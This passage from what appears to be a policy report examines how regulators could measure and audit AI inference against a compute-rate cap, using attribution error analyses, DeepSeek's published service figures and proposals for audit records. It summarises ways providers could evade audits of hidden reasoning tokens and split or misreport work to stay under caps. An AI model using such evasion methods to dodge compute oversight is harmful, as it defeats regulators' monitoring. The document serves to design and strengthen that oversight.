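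If the cap applied to energy, the provider would also have to divide the energy used in shared steps. StepSplit's normalised L1 errors of 0.4 to 6.4 percent fit within a k of 1.3 for most systems. Dividing by tokens produces errors of 13 to 72 percent, which often would not fit.

In the next table, both results are correct but measure different things.

| Choice of definition | Example | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
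| Peak speed or executed operations | Lone request on an H100 | 440 |
| A 158-millisecond window or a one-minute window | 7,142-token prompt | 370 |
| Everyone's operations in the batch or the user's own | Full decode step | 256 |
| Charging each session for a shared prompt or splitting it | 20,000 tokens, 1,000 sessions | 15 |
| Including padding or leaving it out | 10 tokens in 64 rows | 6.4 |
| Equal weight for all operations or weight by bit length | 4-bit model | 4 |
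| Including rejected guesses or leaving them out | Half of four guesses accepted | 2.7 |

A regulator can't cover these differences by choosing a larger k. With k at 440, the undecided band would run from 2.3×10^17 to 4.4×10^22 FLOP/s. The top of that band is about three times the combined peak speed of the 15 million H100 equivalents, so no system on Earth could be clearly over the cap. The law therefore has to set the definitions first, and k should cover only the errors that remain.

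### Random errors and biases

A random error makes some requests look larger and others smaller, so much of it cancels when the provider adds up many requests. A bias pushes them all in the same direction. If each request has a typical random error σ, all have the same bias b, and the N requests are independent and of similar size, the typical error of the sum is

√(b² + σ²/N)

Suppose the random error on each request is 50 percent and the bias is 5 percent. The total error is about 50 percent for one request, 7 percent for 100 requests, and almost exactly 5 percent for 10,000, where nearly all of it is bias.

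Random errors hardly matter near the cap. A system at 10^20 FLOP/s could make about 12 million typical coding-agent calls per minute, and a random error of 50 percent per call would change its total for that minute by about 0.01 percent. The provider should therefore focus on reducing biases.

The energy measurements by Luo and colleagues contain both random and systematic error. When they repeated identical runs on an H100, the energy differed by 0.1 to 4.3 percent, mostly in short runs, and such differences average out. But the shared energy per step differed by 3.0 to 3.7 percent between two H100s, and a provider that calibrated its method on one card and applied it to the other would repeat that error in every step. An error that scaled all the calibrated values equally would cancel, because StepSplit uses them only to divide the total measured by the chip's energy counter. Operation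 counts have no measured total to correct them, so if a provider understates its model's parameter count by 20 percent, the parameter term of every request is 20 percent too low.

StepSplit's simple formula, used without replaying the scheduler, is also biased. It attributes too much compute to long prompts and too little to long answers, as division by tokens does, but to a much smaller degree. These errors would partly cancel for an agent whose requests have both long prompts and long answers, but the formula would overestimate the compute used by an agent that mainly reads documents, however many requests it made.

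Operators can exploit a bias once they know about it. If the official formula leaves out attention, an operator can move work into very long contexts, where the true count is 3.5 times the official one. Random errors are harder to exploit because the operator can't predict them.

Luo and colleagues ran all 255 subsets of each group in random order, so that a chip slowly warming up would not bias the comparison between types of subset.

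### Whether a large agent fills its own batches

Dividing compute arguably becomes easier near the cap, because the requests of an agent that needs 100,000 chips will mostly be batched with each other. When all the requests in a step belong to one agent, any rule assigns the whole step to that agent, and errors in dividing the step among its requests cancel in its total.

The normalised L1 error e lets us calculate how much this helps. An agent's figure can't be off by more than the misassigned fraction of the total, which is e/2. If the agent's true share of the total is s, its relative error is therefore at most

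e/(2s)

An agent's figure is furthest off when all the misassigned energy is taken from that agent or added to it. In that worst case, StepSplit's largest error of 6.4 percent could put the figure for an agent that uses 90 percent of the energy off by 3.6 percent, and the figure for an agent that uses 6 percent off by 53 percent. Division by tokens, with its average error of 98.7 percent for agent traffic, could make the first agent's figure 55 percent too low but at most 11 percent too high, because no agent can be assigned more than the total. It could give the second agent about nine times its correct amount.

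A system at the cap, spread evenly over a fleet with the capacity of 1.7 million H100s, would use 6 percent of the fleet's peak speed. If the chips ran at half their peak speed, the system would account for 12 percent of the operations they executed. The true share would probably be larger, because OpenAI also uses its fleet for research and training. To keep the system's share down to 1 percent, the operator would need access to chips executing 10^22 FLOP/s in total, or about 10 million H100s at peak speed. That is two thirds of the world's capacity as estimated by Epoch AI.

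An agent using around 10^20 FLOP/s can't be a negligible part of the computation around it, but it won't necessarily fill its own batches. A router that sends each request to the least busy server would spread the agent's requests across the whole fleet and mix them with everyone else's. The argument holds only if the provider deliberately keeps the agent's requests together.

For a cap on executed operations, mixing requests barely affects how accurately compute can be divided among them, since each token's operations already belong to one request. But it makes the records harder to collect. If an agent's work is spread evenly over 1,000 servers and the logs from 100 are missing, its measured rate will be 10 percent too low, and the regulator may not notice.

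### A cap of 10^15 FLOP/s

In Keep the Future Human, an international agency would lower the limit if necessary to compensate for better algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train an AI to a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If governments lowered the rate cap at the same pace, it would drop from 10^20 to 10^15 FLOP/s in about ten and a half years. The estimate is for training, so it is only a rough guide to running a model, but a cap of 10^15 is worth considering because it would change nearly all of the calculations above.

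| Quantity | Cap of 10^20 | Cap of 10^15 |
|---|---|---|
| H100s at peak speed | 101,000 | 1 |
| Sessions generating 100 tokens per second | 7.1 million | 71 |
| The same sessions with 50 input tokens per output token | 140,000 | 1.4 |
| Typical coding-agent calls per minute | 12 million | 120 |
| Undecided band for k = 3, in sessions that only generate | 2.4 to 21 million | 24 to 210 |

Here even a single session can be in doubt. The session with 50 input tokens per output token has an estimated rate of 7.1×10^14 FLOP/s. With k at 1.3, its true rate is at most 9.3×10^14, so the regulator can clear it, but with k at 3 the regulator can't. With k at 10, the regulator couldn't decide even the case of eight sessions generating 100 tokens per second.

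The time window could also decide whether an ordinary user breaks the law. If someone pastes a 7,142-token document into the example model, prefill takes about 10^15 FLOP. That puts them at the cap if their compute use is averaged over one second, but at a sixtieth of the cap if it is averaged over a minute in which they do nothing else.

Random errors no longer vanish either. Over the 120 coding-agent calls that fit under the cap in a minute, a random error of 50 percent per call leaves an error of about 4.5 percent in the total. That is still tolerable, but an agent that spreads its work thinly across many servers becomes a serious problem for a cap on energy or chip time. It could run one session on each of 71 servers, each also handling 255 similar requests from other people. The agent's share of each batch would be about 0.4 percent, and StepSplit's largest error could, in the worst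 case, make the usage attributed to it nine times too high. Some of that error would average out over the 71 batches, but any bias would remain.

The number of doubtful cases would grow too. The world's chips could support about 15 million systems at this cap instead of 150, so the regulator could not investigate them individually.

### Error margins in law

In its guidelines on the AI Act, the European Commission (2025) accepts an estimate of training compute if it is accurate, in the provider's best judgement, "within an overall error margin of 30% of the reported estimate", and if the provider documents its method, assumptions and uncertainties. If the provider reports M, the margin allows true values from 0.7M to 1.3M. A rate cap with the same margin would have a slightly wider undecided band than k = 1.3 gives, because 0.7M exceeds the cap only when M is more than 1.43 times the cap.

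But the guidelines apply the threshold of 10^25 FLOP to the estimate itself, with no undecided band for the margin of error. A provider that estimates 9.9×10^24 FLOP doesn't have to notify the Commission yet, even though the true figure could be 1.29×10^25. It must keep monitoring its compute and notify the Commission if the total reaches the threshold.

This is reasonable for a threshold that triggers further duties, because a provider above it may argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it that has equivalent capabilities. Under a rate cap that prohibits a system outright, the same approach would let an operator report the low end of its range and run up to 30 percent above the limit.

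The guidelines also settle many questions of definition. All operations count equally, whatever the number format. If a developer generates 100 synthetic samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Compute used for safety evaluations or for recomputing intermediate results to save memory doesn't count. Individual choices are open to disagreement, but two providers following the same list won't differ by a factor of 100 merely because they measured different things.

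Keep the Future Human proposes that developers of highly capable, general and autonomous AI face strict liability by default, meaning that they would have to pay for harm even if they were not at fault. A safe harbour would restore ordinary liability for systems below a compute threshold. This threshold would be at least ten times lower than the caps, so 10^19 FLOP/s or less for inference. To qualify on this basis, a developer would only have to supply "credible estimates" of its training compute and highest inference rate.

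The safe harbour's large margin below the cap makes up for its weak standard of proof. A system measured below 10^19 FLOP/s is under the cap of 10^20 unless the measurement is wrong by more than a factor of 10. But the safe harbour threshold has its own undecided band. With k at 3, a system measured at 8×10^18 could be running at 2.4×10^19, in which case it should not have qualified. That mistake would change what a victim has to prove in court, but not whether the system may run.

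### Remedies for the undecided band

A safety margin settles readings in the undecided band by assigning the burden of proof. If the provider must prove that it is under the cap, it has to keep M below C/k. If the regulator must prove that the system is over the cap, the provider can let M rise to C × k. For a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s and k = 3, the highest permitted reading is 3.3×10^19 FLOP/s under the first rule and 3×10^20 FLOP/s under the second.

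Putting the burden on the provider gives it a reason to measure accurately. A provider that improves k from 3 to 1.3 can raise its permitted reading from 3.3×10^19 to 7.7×10^19 FLOP/s. Under the other rule, the same improvement would lower the permitted reading from 3×10^20 to 1.3×10^20, so providers would benefit from poor records. Under the first rule, though, some lawful systems will have to slow down because their providers can't prove their rates. With a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s, few systems can be large enough for this to happen, and their providers can afford good records. With a cap of 10^15, the rule would affect small businesses and perhaps individual users.

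Another remedy is to require dedicated servers for any system whose measured rate exceeds C/k. The system then shares no batches with anyone, and the cluster's total is the system's total, as in Aguirre's approximation for steady inference. The European Commission's hardware method for training multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, their average utilisation and the duration of use. Leaving out the duration gives a rate:

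FLOP/s = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation

With utilisation set to 100 percent, the formula gives an upper limit on compute without logs of individual requests. A system confined to 60,000 H100s can't exceed 5.9×10^19 FLOP/s. On 150,000 H100s it could reach 1.5×10^20 FLOP/s, so to meet the cap the provider would have to show that average utilisation stays below 67 percent.

Dedicated servers would waste little for a system at 10^19 FLOP/s, which needs at least 10,000 H100s and should have enough requests to fill its own batches. With a cap of 10^15 FLOP/s, requiring them would be wasteful because many agents would occupy a server with only a few requests at a time. Luo and colleagues tested static batches with lengths taken from real conversations and found that each request's portion of the shared energy fell from 70.6 joules in a batch of 16 to 5.4 joules in a batch of 256. Dedicated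 servers also don't help if an operator splits an agent among several accounts or providers and each part stays below the threshold.

The last remedy is to limit or monitor clusters, which requires no attribution. Keep the Future Human would require stricter verification, including regular permission from a remote authority, for any tightly connected cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s, about 1,000 H100s. *Article II* of If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty sets a much lower threshold, defining a covered cluster as one with more than the capacity of 16 H100s, about 1.6×10^16 FLOP/s. The definition includes chips in different places if they are "networked to perform workloads together", so an operator can't avoid it by spreading the chips across several buildings. Scher and colleagues focus on preventing dangerous training and warn that controls on inference "would require more invasive measures".

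An inspector can check a cluster's size by counting chips, but the company held responsible may not be the one running the AI system. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their computing capacity from cloud companies, while Google rents out much of its own or assigns it to uses outside its AI lab, Google DeepMind. A cluster's owner knows how many chips a customer has rented, but it may not know which agents the customer runs on them.

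A hard limit on cluster size would also treat very different uses alike. Seven million people each receiving 100 tokens per second from the example model would use as much compute as one agent running seven million sessions. Limiting the cluster to 10^20 FLOP/s would restrict both, though only the agent is what the cap is meant to stop. With a limit of 10^15, each cluster would be a single H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory and couldn't hold the example model's 140 gigabytes of weights. To set a cap that low and still let people use models of this size, a government would have to attribute the compute on shared servers.

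## Checking a provider's figures

A government that attributes compute on shared servers relies on a ledger that the provider writes itself. An auditor can add up the operations listed for all sessions and compare the total with things the provider can't easily alter, such as the number of chips, how long they ran and how much electricity they used.

### One day of DeepSeek's service

DeepSeek has published enough about one day of its service to try this comparison. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces the company's account of the 24 hours from noon on 27 February 2025. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models received 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens. The cache supplied 342 billion of the input tokens, so the servers computed the other 266 billion plus the output, or 434 billion tokens. The service used an average of 226.75 nodes with eight H800s each,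 or 1,814 chips. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower links between chips but about the same peak speed in these number formats.

SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 0528 inference benchmarks* lists 671 billion parameters for R1, of which 37 billion are active. V3 has the same design. At two operations per active parameter, each token takes 7.4×10^10 FLOP. The whole day's tokens take 3.2×10^22 FLOP, an average of 3.7×10^17 FLOP/s. In 16-bit arithmetic, 1,814 chips could perform 1.8×10^18 FLOP/s. The table compares this FLOP count with one that adds attention and with two that contain mistakes.

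| Count | FLOP in the day | Average FLOP/s | Share of 16-bit capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed tokens × active parameters | 3.2×10^22 | 3.7×10^17 | 21% |
| The same, plus attention for output tokens | 4.6×10^22 | 5.4×10^17 | 30% |
| Mistake: cached tokens counted as computed | 5.7×10^22 | 6.6×10^17 | 37% |
| Mistake: total parameters instead of active ones | 5.8×10^23 | 6.7×10^18 | 375% |

The attention estimate uses DeepSeek's average of 4,989 cached tokens per output token and V3's published design of 61 layers with 128 attention heads per layer. For each cached token, each head compares 576 numbers and combines 512, so attention takes about 8.5×10^10 FLOP per output token, more than the parameter term. Attention during prefill would add more, but DeepSeek's account doesn't give prompt lengths.

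Comparing the count with capacity catches only the largest mistake. DeepSeek ran most matrix multiplications in 8 bits, which doubles the capacity to 3.6×10^18 FLOP/s, and the count based on total parameters exceeds even that. Counting cached tokens makes the parameter count 79 percent too high, but the result is still within capacity. The comparison can never detect an understated count, which a provider near a cap has a reason to report.

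The auditor therefore has to know why the chips did so much less computation than they could have. Even carefully written programs don't reach a chip's peak speed. DeepSeek's *open infra index* (2025) gives 580 trillion FLOP/s for its 16-bit attention program on the H800, about 59 percent of the 16-bit peak, and up to 1,350 trillion FLOP/s for its 8-bit matrix program, about 68 percent of the 8-bit peak.

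Most of the remaining gap comes from decode. DeepSeek reports 73,700 input tokens per second for each prefill node, including cached tokens, and 14,800 output tokens per second for each decode node. At those speeds, the day's traffic needed about 95 nodes for prefill and 131 for decode. Not counting attention, the prefill chips averaged 30 percent of their 16-bit peak and the decode chips 14 percent. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) points out that a large batch may require the chips to read nearly all 671 billion parameters. Each token goes to eight of the 256 experts in a layer, so a batch of 320 tokens gives each expert only ten on average. The chips also wait for data from one another and for the chip with the most work.

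Idle nights explain less of the gap, because DeepSeek moves nodes to research and training when traffic is low, and the average of 226.75 nodes already reflects this. An auditor who assumed the peak of 278 nodes ran all day would overstate capacity by 23 percent.

The 95 and 131 nodes add up to almost exactly the reported average. DeepSeek probably calculated the speeds from the same totals, so this match is not independent evidence. The one-day cost of $87,072 that Baptista reported for Reuters is not independent either, because dividing it by DeepSeek's assumed $2 per chip-hour and by 24 hours gives the same 1,814 chips. An inspector's count of the chips or an invoice from a company that rented them out would be independent evidence.

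Benchmarks run by others help detect work missing from a provider's figures. SGLang Team's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports running the model on 12 nodes of eight H100s at 52,300 input and 22,300 output tokens per second per node. If none of the benchmark's input came from a cache, DeepSeek's traffic would have needed only 146 nodes at those speeds. Its 227 nodes could then have processed about 55 percent more tokens than it reported. The real margin was probably smaller, because a live service has longer texts and less even traffic than a benchmark. Still, 55 percent is a much tighter limit on unreported work than one based on the chips' rated speed.

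### Correct totals with wrong shares

A ledger may assign energy to the wrong sessions even when its total is right. Luo and colleagues ran StepSplit's online ledger on an H100, which changed the server's speed by at most 0.3 percent. The ledger's total agreed with the chip's energy counter within 0.2 percent for the time the chip was serving requests. But for two groups of 32 requests, the ledger's normalised L1 errors were 0.086 and 0.114, meaning it had assigned about 4 and 6 percent of the energy to the wrong requests.

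Once a second, the ledger divides the measured energy in proportion to its estimated shares, so the charges would add up to the measured total even if the estimates were badly wrong. Agreement within 0.2 percent therefore shows only that the ledger left no energy out. Most of the error between requests comes from using the recorded steps without replaying the scheduler. Luo and colleagues got errors of 0.076 and 0.112 when they applied the same formula to a separate run, so settling the charges every second added little.

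Operation counts aren't scaled to fit a meter, so their agreement with an outside total is better evidence. But it doesn't show whether the provider divided that total correctly among sessions and agents. A provider could move 10^21 FLOP from one agent to a million small accounts without changing the total.

An energy meter is more useful if the auditor predicts its reading from the provider's log. In the H100 measurements for Qwen2.5-7B, a decode step with 256 requests used 9.15 joules. If the provider left half of those requests out of its log, the auditor would predict 5.9 joules, leaving more than a third of the measured energy unexplained. If the provider left out only 15 requests, or 6 percent, about 4 percent of the energy would be unexplained.

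That gap is large enough to detect with good calibration. In tests with subsets of 128 requests, Luo and colleagues predicted energy with an average error of 0.2 to 0.7 percent when they knew which steps had taken place. But the shared energy per step differs even between two H100s, so the auditor would have to calibrate each chip separately. A building's electricity meter would be much less precise, because it also measures the energy used during idle time and by cooling and other equipment.

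### Utilisation readings, missing labels and double counting

A chip's utilisation reading cannot replace these checks, because it measures only how much of the time the chip is running any program. On the H100 that Urista tested, the reading stayed between 97 and 99 percent while output grew sevenfold. The arithmetic for the output tokens used about 1 percent of the chip's peak speed at the lowest load and 8 percent at the highest. Power was somewhat more informative, rising from 469 to 660 watts, but an auditor who assumed that operations grow in proportion to power would have estimated that they increased by only 41 percent.

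Labels can fail even when every machine is running as intended. Urista constructed a month of billing records for two customers whose models were each spread over several machines, with one machine leading the others. When only the leading machines carried the customer's name, 66 percent of the $38,400 bill had no owner. Falling back on another label that every machine carried reduced the unowned share to 4 percent, but it assigned 61 percent of the bill to "vllm", the name of the serving software. Correct labels on the other machines assigned 95.6 percent of the bill to the right customers and left only idle time unassigned.

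These records were artificial, and the failure occurs only if an operator configures the leading machines separately from the rest. The failure would matter for a cap on chip time or energy, because omitting a machine also omits its consumption. A count based on tokens and parameters is less vulnerable, because processing a token takes essentially the same operations whether the model runs on one machine or eight.

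Double counting is a danger for either kind of cap. In another constructed case, an organisation sent most of its requests to OpenAI and Anthropic through a gateway, a program that forwards requests and keeps its own log, but one research team sent its requests directly. The two companies billed $16,393, while the gateway recorded $11,815. Adding both sources counted the gateway's $11,815 twice, and using only the gateway's log missed the research team's $4,578. An auditor adding up an agent's compute from several ledgers would face the same problem, and could avoid it by matching response IDs and counting each one once.

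Urista also found that his program had been reading only the first page of each company's billing records, which covered about a quarter of the spending. Incomplete records look like those from a month with low spending unless someone compares them with an invoice.

### Reasoning tokens that users never see

The operation formula needs accurate token counts, and users often can't check them. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. According to *CoIn* (2025), providers usually hide this text, partly to protect their methods, although it often accounts for most of the bill.

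*Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) describes how a provider can inflate a bill by reporting more tokens than the model generated or by adding worthless text to the reasoning. Both overcharge the customer. Under a cap on executed operations, however, worthless text should count if the model actually generated it, because the chips performed those operations. The same applies to unnecessary model calls by agents, which the paper also warns about.

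Researchers have proposed several audits of hidden tokens. *CoIn* gives a trusted third party a fingerprint of each token, computed from the numbers that represent it in the model. A hash tree combines the fingerprints in pairs until one short code represents them all, so the provider can't later change a token without changing the code. The auditor also tests whether samples of the reasoning are relevant to the question. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) requires less access because its method, PALACE, trains a model to estimate the number of hidden tokens from the prompt and answer alone. A statistical audit collects evidence over many responses, using a running score that shouldn't rise on average if the provider is honest.

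*Token Inflation* (2026) shows how a dishonest provider could defeat all three.

| Audit | What the auditor sees | How the provider evades it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CoIn* | Fingerprints of hidden tokens | Reuses or invents plausible reasoning | Counts 1,469% too high on average, undetected |
| PALACE | Prompt and answer | Rewrites answers, inserts trigger tokens or corrupts training data | Estimates of hidden tokens rise |
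| Statistical audit | Full reasoning text | Overstates some counts and understates others | Net count 50.85% too high |

*CoIn* had detected up to 94.7 percent of inflated counts in its own tests, which did not include this attack. An inflation of 1,469 percent turns 1,000 reasoning tokens into about 15,700. On the 70-billion-parameter example model, the ledger would show 2.2×10^15 FLOP for work that took 1.4×10^14. According to *Token Inflation*, all three audits are weak because the provider controls the evidence, so giving an auditor more of it doesn't guarantee a correct count.

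These results all concern inflated token counts, because the researchers were trying to protect customers from high bills. The results don't show how often an audit would catch a provider that hides tokens to stay under a cap. PALACE might detect an implausibly low count, but reasoning lengths vary so much between questions that a moderate reduction could pass as normal. *CoIn*'s hash tree would not help if the provider removed half of the reasoning before building the tree.

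### Recomputing a sample

An auditor with access to the model can test an individual entry by feeding in the recorded prompt, reasoning and answer together and calculating how likely the model was to choose each recorded token. This takes a single prefill. If the provider had cut a passage from the reasoning, the text after the cut would probably contain tokens that the model was unlikely to choose. Generating the answer again is a poor test, because the model may choose different words.

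Suppose a fraction f of the ledger's entries are false and recomputation exposes a false entry with probability q. If the auditor tests n entries at random, the chance of finding at least one false entry is

1 − (1 − fq)^n

If 1 percent of entries are false and the test always detects them, checking 300 randomly chosen requests gives an auditor a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If the test detects only half of them, the chance falls to 78 percent, and the auditor needs to check about 600 requests to bring it back to 95 percent. Large requests matter most for a cap, so it makes sense to select requests with probability proportional to their recorded operations. But a provider could then understate a request's operations to make its selection less likely, so the auditor should also choose some requests regardless of size.

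Testing a thousandth of DeepSeek's traffic for that day would take little computation, roughly as much as three or four of its 1,814 chips performed. This is more than a thousandth of the chips' work because the auditor would also have to process the cached prompt text.

Honest providers would fail some tests if the auditor demanded identical answers. In the experiments by Xin and colleagues, a change in load alone altered 2.5 percent of answers to maths problems, which would produce seven or eight false alarms in a sample of 300. A provider could avoid these false alarms with a deterministic system like the one from Qin and colleagues. With ordinary software, the auditor has to allow small differences in the probabilities, and a provider could hide small changes within that allowance.

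Recomputation also can't find requests that the provider never recorded. The auditor can check for such omissions by sending test requests from ordinary accounts and seeing whether they appear in the ledger. If the provider omits 1 percent of all requests at random, 300 test requests again have a 95 percent chance of exposing it. Test requests wouldn't help if the provider left out only the requests of a single large agent, so the auditor would have to depend on the chip and energy totals.

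### What to record and what it reveals

An auditor needs at least the following records to carry out these checks.

| Record | What it allows the auditor to check | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in service, running time and energy readings | The ledger's total | The provider's size and spare capacity |
| Duration of each step and tokens processed for each request | The division among requests and their timing | When each user was active |
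| Model version, and new, cached, reasoning, output, drafted, checked and accepted tokens | The operation count of a request | The lengths of prompts and answers |
| Response, session, account and parent-task identifiers | An agent's total, and duplicate entries | How an organisation divides its work |
| Full text of sampled requests, including reasoning | The token counts, by recomputation | Everything in the conversation |

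For a mixture-of-experts model under an energy cap, the provider would need to add which experts each request used.

A complete step log for DeepSeek's 168 billion daily output tokens would need about one entry per token, or 2.7 terabytes a day at 16 bytes each. Users received 20 to 22 tokens per second, so recording one total per request per second would reduce the log to about 8 billion entries and 130 gigabytes. Those totals are enough to check a cap on operations. To divide energy, an auditor also needs to know how many requests shared each step, which the totals omit, so a provider under an energy cap would have to keep more detail.

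The provider can replace names with random identifiers and keep the key separately, but activity patterns may still identify a user. For example, a log that shows hundreds of sub-agents starting at nine each weekday could identify a particular company. Records of shared cached text can also reveal that two customers sent the same document.

The text needed for recomputation is far more sensitive, but the provider doesn't have to keep most of it for long. It could give the auditor a hash of each conversation as soon as the conversation ends. If the auditor selected a thousandth of the conversations every hour, the provider could delete its audit copies of the rest. The hash would prevent the provider from rewriting a conversation after its selection, though not from recording a false version in the first place. The provider could limit what the auditor learns from the selected conversations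 by letting the auditor run the model on the provider's premises and take away only the results.
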